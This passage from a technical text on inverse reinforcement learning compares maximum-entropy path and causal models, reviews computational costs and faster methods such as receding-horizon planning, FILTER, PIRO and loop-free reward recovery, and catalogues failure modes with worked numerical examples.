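As in the 2008 method, maximum likelihood leads to the same weights. The probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities, and only the former depend on w. The logarithm of each action probability is Qₜ − Vₜ. Substituting the formula for Qₜ makes the values of successive states cancel on average, which leaves

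L(w) = w·μ_E − E[V₀(s₀)] + constant.

Apart from the constant, this is −g(w), so maximising the likelihood is the same as solving the dual. (With γ below 1, Gleave and Toyer raise each action probability to the power γᵗ to keep the two equal.)

The cancellation requires the demonstrated transitions to occur at their true rates, and in a small sample they may not. Suppose the expert takes the shortcut once in ten trips and reaches the goal. The observed number of falls is zero, so feature matching pushes the weight on a fall towards minus infinity. The likelihood of the expert's choices is highest at a weight of −4.39, because the shortcut counts as a 50% risk of falling whatever the outcome of that trip. With few demonstrations, it is safer to replace μ_E with the features that the observed actions would produce on average.

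When every transition is certain, the cancellation is exact for each path. With γ = 1, the log-probability of a path from s₀ is its total reward minus V₀(s₀), so

P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) / exp(V₀(s₀)).

This is the 2008 path distribution, with Z = exp(V₀(s₀)).

### Nonlinear rewards

The likelihood also works for rewards that aren't a weighted sum of known features. Let r_w(s, a) be any smooth function with adjustable parameters w, such as a neural network. The backward pass stays the same, since it needs only a number for each state and action. In the gradient, the derivative of the reward replaces the features:

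∇L(w) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_w(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_model[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_w(sₜ, aₜ) ].

For a linear reward, ∇r_w is φ and this reduces to the earlier gradient. Gleave and Toyer note that the justification from maximum entropy and feature matching no longer holds for a nonlinear reward, although the method still seems to work well in practice. One early extension learned rewards from pixels in grid worlds.

Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also no longer holds when the reward is a neural network, because the guarantee relies on fixed features. With a network, the quantities to match change along with w, so matching them at one setting of w doesn't imply equal performance under the expert's true reward.

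The search can also stop at the wrong reward. Suppose we model the commuter's reward for using the motorway as −θ² and start the search at θ = 0. The model predicts motorway use on 50% of trips, while the commuter uses it on 30%. But the derivative of the reward, −2θ, is zero, so the gradient is zero and θ never changes. From any other starting point, small enough steps lead to θ = 0.92 or −0.92, both of which give the correct reward of −0.847.

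### The case for the path formula

Snoswell and colleagues show that the path formula has an exact derivation after all. Let q(y) be the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities along y. They look for the distribution over paths that matches the expert's features and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q,

Σ P(y) · (ln P(y) − ln q(y)),

a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the deterministic case, gives exactly the 2008 formula. The path model is therefore the closest match to the transition dynamics among all distributions that reproduce the expert's features.

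This removes the objection that the formula is only a rough approximation, but the "closest" distribution can still have transition probabilities that differ from the real ones. For a distribution that keeps the real transition probabilities, ln P(y) − ln q(y) is the sum of the log action probabilities, so the divergence equals minus the causal entropy (with γ = 1). Both models therefore minimise the same quantity, but the causal model has to keep the real transitions, while the path model may distort them if it accepts the resulting addition to the divergence. In the example, making the lucky shortcut certain adds ln 2, the same 0.69 as before.

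*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) reaches the same conclusion from the forward problem. An agent that can adjust the transition probabilities becomes risk-seeking, and fixing them at their true values restores the ordinary average over next states. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) notes that the best distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true transition probabilities.

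Snoswell and colleagues suggest reading the path distribution as a policy that varies over time, and argue that learning all behaviour jointly may make it more powerful in complex problems. That reading is doubtful when transitions are random, because an agent that copies the distribution's action probabilities no longer matches the expert's feature expectations. In the fitted example, the agent would take the shortcut on 40% of trips and fall on 20%, twice as often as the expert.

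### Tests with random outcomes

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2010 on a pursuit game with three agents on a 4 × 4 grid. Each agent had its own probability of moving successfully, between 0.2 and 1, and its own reward, between −1 and 1, for sharing a square with each of the others. Under some settings, an agent would help its pursuer corner a more desirable target so that the agent itself could escape.

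The agents chose optimal actions for a planning horizon that varied at random, so the data came from neither model. In each of six settings, each model was trained on five runs of 40 steps and then used to predict the actions in a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted better than the model that averages over future states as the path formula does. The test favoured the causal model in one respect, because the agents planned with the true transition probabilities, as that model assumes.

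*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a five-step version of the risky shortcut. The goal gives a reward of 1 for each step spent there, so a lucky shortcut yields more than the safe path. The path model and the causal model both received demonstrations from an optimal policy, and each ran 15 times with different random seeds. The causal model performed well and the path model performed poorly. This confirms that the fault affects working code, though the task was designed to expose it.

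### Choosing between them

The causal model assumes that the demonstrator knows the probability of each outcome but not which one will occur, and judges a gamble by its average value. People often misjudge probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, believing that it fails 80% of the time when it really fails 50% of the time. A weight of −1.73 on a fall explains this choice, but a learner using the true probabilities infers −2.77.

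The path formula fits better when the demonstrator can partly foresee or influence outcomes that the learner treats as chance. For example, a commuter who hears a traffic report before leaving may take a risky road only on days when it is clear, and so find it clear more often than it is on average. Adding the report to the state is still a better solution than using the path formula, because the causal model can then represent what the commuter knew.

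The path formula and the causal model give the same result when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are mildly random, the results differ little, because the two backward passes differ by about half the variance of the next state's value. If a slip happens half the time and lowers that value by 0.2, the difference is 0.005 per step. When an unlucky outcome lowers the reward by several units, the learner should use the causal model. Both models sum over the same next states in each sweep, so the path formula doesn't reduce the work of exact computation. Its simpler form is mainly useful to later methods that estimate the gradient from sampled paths, and these generally assume deterministic transitions.

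## What a run costs and how the cost has been cut

The running time of a classical method is roughly

outer iterations × (one forward solve + one estimate of the feature expectations).

Correcting the weights usually adds little, because it involves one number per feature rather than one per state.

Abbeel and Ng's grid of 128 × 128 squares has 16,384 states and four actions. If γ = 0.99, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most 0.99, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most ln 1000 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 687 sweeps. In each sweep, the program multiplies every stored transition probability by the value of the resulting state. This takes 4 × 16,384² multiplications if the program stores a probability for every action and pair of states, but only 4 × 4 × 16,384 if it stores just the four squares that each action can lead to.

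| Stored transitions | One sweep | One solve | 30 solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of states | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 7.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Four successors per action | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁹ |

At a billion multiplications per second, 30 solves, about the number of rounds Abbeel and Ng ran, take about six hours in the first case and five seconds in the second. Estimating the feature expectations adds about a quarter to the five seconds if the policy picks one action per state. Under maximum entropy, every action has some probability, so the forward pass takes about as much computation as the backward pass.

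The discount factor matters too. The same thousandfold reduction takes 66 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and about 6,900 with γ = 0.999.

### More variables and unknown transitions

Dividing each of d variables into ten bins gives 10^d states. A pendulum, like a grid, has only two variables, its angle and speed, so it has 100 states. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, which makes 14 variables and 10¹⁴ states. Storing one eight-byte value per state would take 800 terabytes.

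These counts also assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Otherwise it has to try actions and observe what happens, which usually takes more resources than the arithmetic. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) distinguishes efficiency in expert data from efficiency in interaction. A method may learn from a handful of demonstrations and still need very many trials. Those trials cause wear on a physical robot, and a financial market may change during training.

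### Warm starts and partial solves

The simplest saving is a warm start, which begins each forward solve from the previous values instead of from zero. On the grid, rewards of at most 1 give values of at most 100, so 687 sweeps from zero reduce the error to 0.1. If the latest correction changed no reward by more than 0.01, the old values are off by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and 230 sweeps are enough. A warm start loses no accuracy, but it helps less in the projection method, where the weights can change direction completely between rounds.

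A partial solve stops before the values have converged. This saves more computation, but the learner then corrects the reward using the behaviour of a policy that isn't yet the correct one for that reward.

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used both ideas on a road network with 200 million states and 110 million training routes. They split the network into regions and trained a separate reward for each. For the warm start, they used Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path search, to find the reward of the best route from every road segment to the destination, and started soft value iteration from those values. Normally, only the destination starts with a value, and the sweeps have to spread it across the whole map.

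Their receding horizon inverse planning runs only H sweeps from that starting point. The model driver chooses randomly for H steps and then follows the best route. With H = 0, the method is maximum margin planning without the margin, and with unlimited H it is maximum-entropy IRL.

In the three-route network, where routes 1 and 2 share a road as far as a fork, the partial solve with H = 1 has the same label bias as the action-by-action model. Setting H = 2 removes the bias because the solve then includes both continuations at the fork. In a large network, it still leaves out any forks more than H steps away.

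| Change | Training speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from best-route values | 16% faster | No loss |
| Follow the best route after 10 steps | 70% faster than maximum entropy | Slightly better |
| Merge and split road segments | 2.7 times as fast | Almost no change |

Barnes and colleagues suggest that H = 10 gave the best routes because people weigh all the alternatives nearby and approximate beyond that. In tests on nine cities, the partial solve matched 50.3% of driving routes exactly, only slightly more than the 50.1% for maximum entropy with the same form of reward. The reward model mattered more, as the partial solve matched only 45.5% with a linear reward. The best model combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment, and had about 360 million parameters. One adjustment corrected a street in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private because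 of a gate that never closes.

Training the global model took 1.4 years of GPU time. The model matched 49.6% of routes, compared with 42.8% for expected travel time with hand-tuned penalties. A direct solver for the forward pass saved time only on networks of up to about 10,000 nodes. Storing only the nonempty entries, another attempt to save time, was 50 times slower on the hardware used.

### Restricting or sampling the paths

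Ziebart and colleagues saved computing time in their Pittsburgh work by counting only reasonably good routes, but this gives every other route a probability of zero, even if a driver takes it. Barnes and colleagues considered similar pruning but noted that each origin-destination pair would need its own pruned network.

Importance sampling estimates the model's feature counts from a sample of paths. The learner draws paths from some convenient policy and gives each path y the weight

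exp(w·f(y)) / probability of its actions under that policy.

The weighted average of the features then estimates their expectation under the model. The transition probabilities appear in both the path formula and the sampling probabilities, so they cancel, and the weights can be computed without them. Relative entropy IRL (2011) draws its sample from a fixed policy, so it needs no forward solve. Because it relies on the path formula, it also gives lucky outcomes too much probability.

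Sampling works badly when the fixed policy rarely takes the paths that are most probable under the model. Suppose the policy chooses evenly among 10,000 paths, and one of them earns 10 units more reward than each of the others. That path has 69% of the model's probability, but a sample of 1,000 paths misses it 90% of the time. Guided cost learning (2016) improves the sampling policy under the current reward between corrections. The sample then covers the most probable paths, but the learner must again solve part of the forward problem.

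Adversarial training goes further in the same direction. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016), a classifier learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and its output serves as the reward. The algorithm adjusts the learner's policy slightly to increase that reward, then trains the classifier again, so it never has to find an optimal policy along the way.

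Sen and Bhatnagar explain that this still takes so much interaction because the usual policy update discards its experience after one step, and the interplay between several networks forces the steps to be small. The reward is also hard to reuse. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs ½ for every pair they visit, so the final reward is constant on those pairs and gives no information about what the expert wanted.

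### Starting the learner from expert states

Much of the learner's interaction with the environment is exploration. If a combination lock gives a reward only after T correct choices in a row, with |A| options each time, the learner may have to try a large share of the |A|ᵀ combinations. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that standard IRL can need a number of interactions of this order to get within half of the best possible value, even though the demonstrations already show which states lie on the way to the reward.

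Their remedy is to start the learner in states that the expert visited. One version works backwards in time. For the last step, it places the learner in states the expert reached at that point and finds a good action there. It then moves one step earlier, keeps the later choices fixed, and repeats. At each step, an adversary picks the reward that best separates the learner from the expert. The number of interactions per step is of order

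T³|A|²/ε² · log(number of policies × number of rewards),

where ε is the error allowed at each step and the policies and rewards come from finite lists.

This replaces exponential growth in T with polynomial growth, but the learner's total loss can reach εT², because one early mistake may take it to states the expert never visited. Standard IRL's loss grows only in proportion to T. With 100 steps, four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a permitted loss of 10, ε has to be 0.001, and all 100 steps together need about 10¹⁵ interactions, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The exponential bound is about 10⁶⁰. Even 10¹⁵ interactions is far too many for a robot, so the evidence that the method is practical has to come from experiments.

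Behaviour cloning can also have a loss that grows with T², but the new method does better in some problems because it looks ahead. Suppose the agent earns reward in the top two of three rows, the expert always stays in the middle row, and the learner sometimes slips down a row at step 2. A clone stays in the middle at step 1, so a slip drops it to the bottom row, where it earns no reward. A learner that has simulated its later choices moves up at step 1, so a slip only returns it to the middle row.

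Swamy and colleagues' method, FILTER, starts some episodes from expert states and others from ordinary starting states. With 25 demonstrations, it found strong policies with less interaction than a well-tuned version of GAIL in four of five simulated robot tasks. Starting from an expert state half the time worked best for walking and running, while doing so every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

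The method requires putting the learner into any chosen state, which is usually possible in a simulator but not in the real world. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes a way to avoid such resets: the learner adds expert transitions to its store of past experience and uses the expert's next action when estimating how good a state is. This sped up learning on simulated robots. But *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even with expert data added this way, an ordinary learner may still try every path in a tree to find out that the ones the expert avoided are worth little.

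### One policy step per reward step

Instead of finishing each forward solve, a learner can alternate between improving the policy once and correcting the reward once. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave such a single-loop method its first guarantee for nonlinear rewards. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the soft value of every action under the current policy and reward.
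2. Make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value.
3. Move the reward parameters along the difference between one demonstrated path and one path sampled from the new policy.

The reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up with it. The number of rounds needed to bring the gradient measure below ε grows as 1/ε². The method converges to the maximum-entropy solution for linear rewards, but for nonlinear rewards it is guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero.

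The guarantee assumes the values in step 1 are exact. On the 128 × 128 grid, evaluating one policy from scratch takes 687 sweeps, as many as value iteration, so a round saves no computation unless it starts from the previous values. In larger problems, Zeng and colleagues replace the exact evaluation with a few updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a value network.

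In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption of exact values and extended the analysis to rewards given by very wide two-layer neural networks. They analyse a nested version, which makes k + 2 value updates in round k, and a single-loop version, which makes one per round. As the networks grow wide, both versions approach a stationary point, and they prove that this point is a global optimum for the single-loop version.

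| Version | Rounds | Value updates in all |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, growing inner loop | order ε⁻⁴ | order ε⁻⁸ |
| Single loop | order ε⁻⁸ | order ε⁻⁸ |

The last column comes from summing 2 + 3 + 4 + … over the rounds. By these bounds, the single loop doesn't reduce the total number of value updates, and it corrects the reward far more often. Halving ε multiplies the work by 256 in either version. Bounds like these can be far higher than the actual work, but they give no reason to prefer one loop over two.

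In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran 10 episodes of SAC before each reward step, starting from the previous networks, so they partially solved for the policy each time rather than making a single update. With one demonstration for each of four simulated robots, the learner reached between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's reward.

IQ-Learn (2021) learns only a soft value for each state-action pair, without a separate reward, and derives both a policy and a reward from these values. This takes less computation, but Zeng and colleagues object that the values depend on the training environment, so the reward they imply transfers poorly. Swamy and colleagues add that such a method uses samples to learn values that include the dynamics, then has to remove the dynamics to get the reward.

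If the learner measures its fit to the expert by something other than likelihood, the outer step also becomes computationally demanding. The learner has to work out how the solved policy would respond to a small change in the reward, which involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column per policy parameter. For 10,000 parameters, that matrix has 100 million entries. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that at the solved policy this matrix is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the parameters. They approximate its inverse from a compressed sketch without building the full matrix, but the learner still has to solve the forward problem.

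### A trust region for the reward

Gradient steps on the reward can overshoot and make the fit worse. To prevent this, *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adapts trust region methods from forward reinforcement learning, which limit each policy update to a range in which improvement is certain.

They first solve the forward problem for the current reward, then hold that policy fixed while searching for a better reward. With the policy fixed, the expert's lead in value is a cheap estimate of the new log-likelihood. If no reward changes by more than ε, they prove that

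new log-likelihood ≥ estimate − Cε, where C ≥ 2|A|/(1−γ)².

Choosing the reward that maximises the right-hand side therefore cannot lower the likelihood if every forward solve is exact. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first formal stability guarantee in IRL.

The guarantee is weak because maximizing the right-hand side leaves the reward, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. Each policy makes 1/(1−γ) discounted visits in total, so changing every reward by at most ε can raise the estimate by at most 2ε/(1−γ). The penalty is always larger than that, so any change lowers the right-hand side. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the full formula gives C ≈ 2.7 billion, although 200 would be enough to block every change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often so large that the updates are too small.

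The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable coefficient that grows when the reward changes by more than a target amount and shrinks when it changes by less. It also replaces the exact forward solve with several rounds of SAC starting from the previous policy. The guarantee no longer holds with either change, so the evidence for PIRO is experimental. The table gives average rewards over five runs. The learner had one demonstration for each task except the pen task, for which it had ten.

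| Task | Expert | PIRO | Single loop of Zeng and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,536 |
| Walker in a large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | 44 |

PIRO did best on every task except the hopper, with a large gain in the mazes, and its learning curves were steadier than most. A PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as the single loop's 93 to 166 and much longer than GAIL's 3 to 14. Chen and colleagues argue that steadier progress makes up for the long rounds because fewer are needed. FILTER did poorly in the same tests, scoring 78 on a two-legged walker whose expert scored 5,525. Those runs used one demonstration, whereas Swamy and colleagues had used 25, which may explain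 part of the difference.

### Recovering the reward in one pass

A learner that already has a good estimate of the expert's policy can derive a reward from it. Arora and Doshi describe an early example, SCIRL, which treats the expert's actions as labels and finds reward weights with a classifier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops the idea for maximum-entropy experts. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking it, soft value iteration returns exactly the expert's policy, so behaviour cloning already produces a reward that explains the behaviour.

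For a maximum-entropy expert in the three-route network, the log probabilities are ln ⅓ = −1.099 for route 3, ln ⅔ = −0.405 for the shared road and ln ½ = −0.693 for each branch at the fork. Every complete route totals −1.099, so the three are correctly rated as equally good. But the true rewards are all zero, and if something changes beyond the fork, these values make the shared road look better than route 3.

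To choose one reward from all those that fit, the user applies the same convention as Hao and colleagues and fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy. For example, the reward of one familiar action per state might be zero. The method then has three steps:

1. Estimate the expert's policy with any classifier, and take logarithms.
2. Evaluate the reference policy, using those logarithms (minus the fixed averages) as rewards.
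3. Set each action's reward to its value minus the reference policy's average value in that state, plus the fixed average.

In the network, let route 3 and route 1 be the reference actions, with rewards of zero. The fork has a value of −0.693, so the shared road has a value of −0.405 − 0.693 = −1.099, the same as route 3. Subtracting the reference value leaves zero for both, and the same step gives zero for both branches at the fork. One evaluation therefore recovers the true rewards without a forward solve.

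This depends on the reference rewards really being zero. A wrong choice can harm transfer, but it doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same MDP. The method's error bounds also require the expert to take every action with some probability and the data to cover the states that matter. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) instead choose a reward by least squares, and they also prove bounds for finite samples.

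Control engineers have a similar method for systems with linear dynamics. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the repeated updates with a single convex optimisation problem. Like the linear program over visit rates, this problem can be large but is solved only once. Allowing for errors in the model requires some iteration again.

For continuous actions, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, get the expert's policy from a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions by small corrections. The direction of each correction approximates the slope of the expert's log-probability, and for a maximum-entropy expert this equals the slope of the soft action value, up to known terms. The learner uses it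 in three stages:

1. Fit a value network whose slopes match those corrections and which ranks expert actions above slightly altered ones. Then fit the soft value of each state.
2. Estimate an offset for each state, because slopes show how actions in a state compare but not how states compare. The learner prefers offsets that keep the implied rewards small, and sets the value to zero where an episode has ended.
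3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from the value of each action, and train a reward network on the result.

Each stage runs once on recorded data. If the corrections are exact and the expert fits the model, stage 1 recovers the action values up to the offset. Stage 2 isn't guaranteed to find the true offset, because changing the offset is the same as potential shaping, so the demonstrations can't determine it. The preference for small rewards is another convention. Still, performance fell in every task when Chen and colleagues left the offset out.

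They compared training times in hours, giving every method the same number of steps. The loop-free figures include training the diffusion model.

| Task | Loop-free | Fastest other method | Single loop of Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 9.76 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 13.80 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 13.33 |
| Robot kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 18.42 |
| Pushing a block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 9.50 |
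| Robot hand turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 18.52 |

The loop-free method was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the next fastest method. The single-loop method was the slowest on every task, although it was designed to save time. The loop-free method's recovered rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true reward, at 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best method. Its performance declined with half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because its first stage relies on expert actions close to each situation it evaluates.

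### Removed or only moved

Most of these methods still do the inner loop's work of finding a policy for the current reward, but they change when it is done. A single-loop learner spreads one long forward solve across many reward updates, and adversarial training and PIRO do much the same. Starting the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations makes the solve easier, but it is still needed.

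The one-pass methods avoid the repeated forward solves. On the 128 × 128 grid, evaluating one fixed reference policy takes about 4.5 × 10⁷ multiplications, 1/120 as many as 30 forward solves. But the learner must first know the expert's policy in every state that affects the answer. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment on that grid, copying the expert's actions required far more expert paths than IRL did. The one-pass methods therefore need less computation but more demonstrations, so they suit a company with millions of recorded trips better than a surgeon's robot with ten demonstrations.

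The loop's statistical guarantees have also improved. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for linear rewards the excess error of the maximum causal entropy approach falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated paths. Earlier bounds gave 1/√n, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error now takes 10 times as many paths rather than 100. The result doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state. They also show that with random transitions, matching features remains a convex problem, but maximising the likelihood of the observed actions generally does not. It is still unclear whether the likelihood version can be solved efficiently in that case.

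Even a one-pass method returns only a reward, not a policy. Chen and colleagues had to train a policy with SAC to evaluate their reward in the mazes and the kitchen. Planning with a recovered reward on a new map also requires solving the forward problem at least once for that map.

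## How runs fail and how to check the result

A faster solver can still recover the wrong reward. Some runs fail visibly because the weights or the partition function never settle. Others converge smoothly to a reward that leads to bad plans.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights keep growing while the likelihood barely changes | The demonstrations lie at the limit of what any policy can do | Look for features at their minimum or maximum in every demonstration | Penalise large weights |
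| ln Z rises with every extra sweep | Loops add paths faster than their costs suppress them | Double the number of sweeps | Start from higher costs, or limit path length |
| Features match, but the model predicts single paths badly | The features omit something the expert responds to | Compare model and expert on separate parts of the data | Add the missing information to the state |
| The policy stalls, or rushes to finish | Long or short episodes earn a hidden bonus | Add a constant to every reward and solve again | Give the ending its own feature |
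| One feature never matches | The assumed transitions are wrong | Compare predicted next states with recorded ones | Re-estimate the transitions |
| Weights differ widely between samples | There are too few demonstrations | Refit on resampled paths | Record more paths, or use fewer features |

### Weights that never settle

If the commuter crosses the bridge on every recorded trip, no finite bridge weight b matches the data, so b keeps rising. With a step size of 4, b is about 6.0 after 100 steps and 10.6 after 10,000. The last 9,900 steps raise the average log-likelihood by only 0.0025, so the returned weight depends mainly on when the program stops.

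A small sample can cause this by chance. A commuter who crosses the bridge on 80% of trips has an 11% chance of crossing it ten times in a row. A model fitted to those ten trips assigns almost no probability to a trip that avoids the bridge.

Regularisation prevents this by penalising large weights. The learner maximises L(w) − (λ/2)‖w‖², whose gradient is μ_E − μ − λw, so b stops rising when the remaining gap equals λb. This happens at b = 1.63 (a bridge share of 84%) with λ = 0.1, and at b = 3.36 (97%) with λ = 0.01.

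Ziebart and colleagues describe a weight penalty whose strength comes from the data. The demonstrations give only an estimate of μ_E, so the learner can accept any model whose expectation for feature i is within εᵢ of that estimate. Dudík and Schapire proved that maximising entropy under these looser constraints is the same as maximising the likelihood minus Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|. For two features that are each 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence after 219 trips.

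With that ε, the bridge share stops at 90%, where b = ln 9 = 2.20. For the original commuter, who uses the motorway on 30% of trips, the model predicts 40% and the motorway weight shrinks from −0.847 to −0.405. A feature gets a weight of exactly zero if the model predicts it to within ε without that weight.

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) match features to learn how fraudsters choose successive payments. They combine a squared penalty with a hard limit on each weight. A weight that ends at the limit shows the direction of a preference but not its strength.

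### Sums that grow without limit

At the junction with two circular roads, each lap lowers the reward by 0.5 but multiplies the total weight by 1.21, so Z is infinite. In a program, the computed value of ln Z rises by about 0.19 with every sweep instead of levelling off.

For a whole network, let M be a matrix over all states except the goal. Its entry for s and s′ is the sum of exp(r(s, a)) over the actions that lead from s to s′. The sum over paths contains I + M + M² + …, which is finite exactly when every eigenvalue of M has absolute value below 1. At the junction, M is the single number 2eʳ, so the reward r for each lap must be below −ln 2 ≈ −0.693.

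Even when the sum is finite, the predicted behaviour can be absurd. At a cost of 0.7 per lap, the model's driver makes about 145 laps on average before leaving. If a search passes through such weights, the huge visit counts make it take huge steps, so it should start from high costs and use small steps.

Discounting rewards doesn't make the sum over paths converge when paths can end after any number of laps, although Ziebart and colleagues write that it always does. With γ = 0.9, the lap costs on a path total at most 5, so each of infinitely many paths has a weight of at least e⁻⁵. Soft value iteration for the causal model does converge, because it discounts the next state's whole value, including the entropy bonus. If leaving the junction earns nothing further, the junction's value settles at 2.66. But the costs still aren't sensible, because at that value the driver starts another lap 93%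 of the time.

### Features that leave something out

Let ξ(s) be the part of the expert's reward that the features can't express, so that R(s) = w·φ(s) + ξ(s). Abbeel and Ng state that the learner's loss then grows at most in proportion to the largest |ξ(s)|. The constant follows from their matching argument. The learner and the expert earn nearly the same from w·φ, and each can gain or lose at most max|ξ|/(1−γ) from the rest, so

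loss ≤ ε + 2 max|ξ(s)| / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, an unexplained reward of 0.05 per step can cost up to 10, when a policy's value is at most 100.

A learner can therefore match the feature averages exactly and still choose badly. Suppose the commuter crosses the bridge only to collect a passenger, which happens on half of all days, and a wrong choice on any day loses 1. The learner's features don't record which days these are. Because the bridge share is 50%, the learner infers a weight of zero and crosses at random. Its feature gap is zero, but it chooses wrongly half the time and loses an average of 0.5 per trip. Splitting the trips by day would expose the problem, because the commuter's bridge share is 100% on some days and 0% on others, while the model predicts 50% on all of them.

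The recovered weights can also reflect constraints as if they were preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity models, warns that this can happen when a model omits states. Suppose roadworks close the motorway on 40% of days and the commuter uses it on half of the days it is open. The commuter then uses it on 30% of all days, so a learner that doesn't know about the closures infers the familiar weight of −0.847 instead of the correct weight of zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options the expert had can be catastrophic.

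A linear reward may also have the right features but lack their combinations. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested learners on a grid of coloured objects. The reward is −1 near an object of one colour, or +1 if an object of a second colour is also near. No weighted sum of the two distances can express this. A reward based on distances in a curved feature space did better than both the linear reward and a neural network.

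### Endings that act as rewards

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if episodes have a fixed or otherwise controlled length, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes. Suppose two routes to the same goal each have a total reward of zero, but one takes three steps and the other five. The maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the longer route's probability to 88%, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 12%. This effect, where the general level of the reward favors long or short episodes, is called termination bias.

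An adversarial learner's reward can favor shorter or longer episodes before the learner has learned anything. Suppose the reward is ln D, where D is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Since D is below 1, the reward at every step is negative. If D = ½ throughout, a robot that falls over after 10 steps scores −6.9, and one that walks for 1,000 steps scores −693. If the reward is −ln(1 − D) instead, it is positive at every step, so a robot that merely stays upright scores well. In a task where survival counts as success, that robot looks as if it has learned from the expert.

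A recording that ends early can introduce the same error. If a camera stops after ten minutes and the learner treats the cutoff as the expert reaching a goal, it will infer that the expert wanted to finish in the last recorded state.

Padding every path to the same length, as the exact maximum-entropy algorithm does, doesn't fully remove the bias from path length. The "finished" state has a fixed reward of zero, so adding a positive constant to the reward of every other state still favours longer paths. Giving the finished state its own feature, with a learned weight, removes this effect. The data should also distinguish episodes that the expert ended from those that a time limit cut short.

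### Wrong transitions and too few paths

Wrong transition probabilities can make a learned weight too high or too low. In the earlier shortcut example, the expert takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, and half of those attempts fail. The correct causal weight on a fall is −2.77. The learner can fit that weight either to the expert's choices or to the observed falls.

| Assumed failure rate | Weight fitted to choices | Weight fitted to falls |
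|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | −2.77 | −2.77 |
| 25% | −5.55 | −1.62 |
| 5% | −27.7 | Rises without limit |

In the last row, even an agent that always took the shortcut would fall on only 5% of trips, while the expert falls on 10%, so the learner keeps raising the weight as if the expert were trying to fall. The mistake could be detected from the recorded transitions, because if the failure rate were really 5%, five or more falls in ten attempts would happen only about once in 16,000 samples. Skalse and Abate cite an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that is meant to tolerate errors in the transitions.

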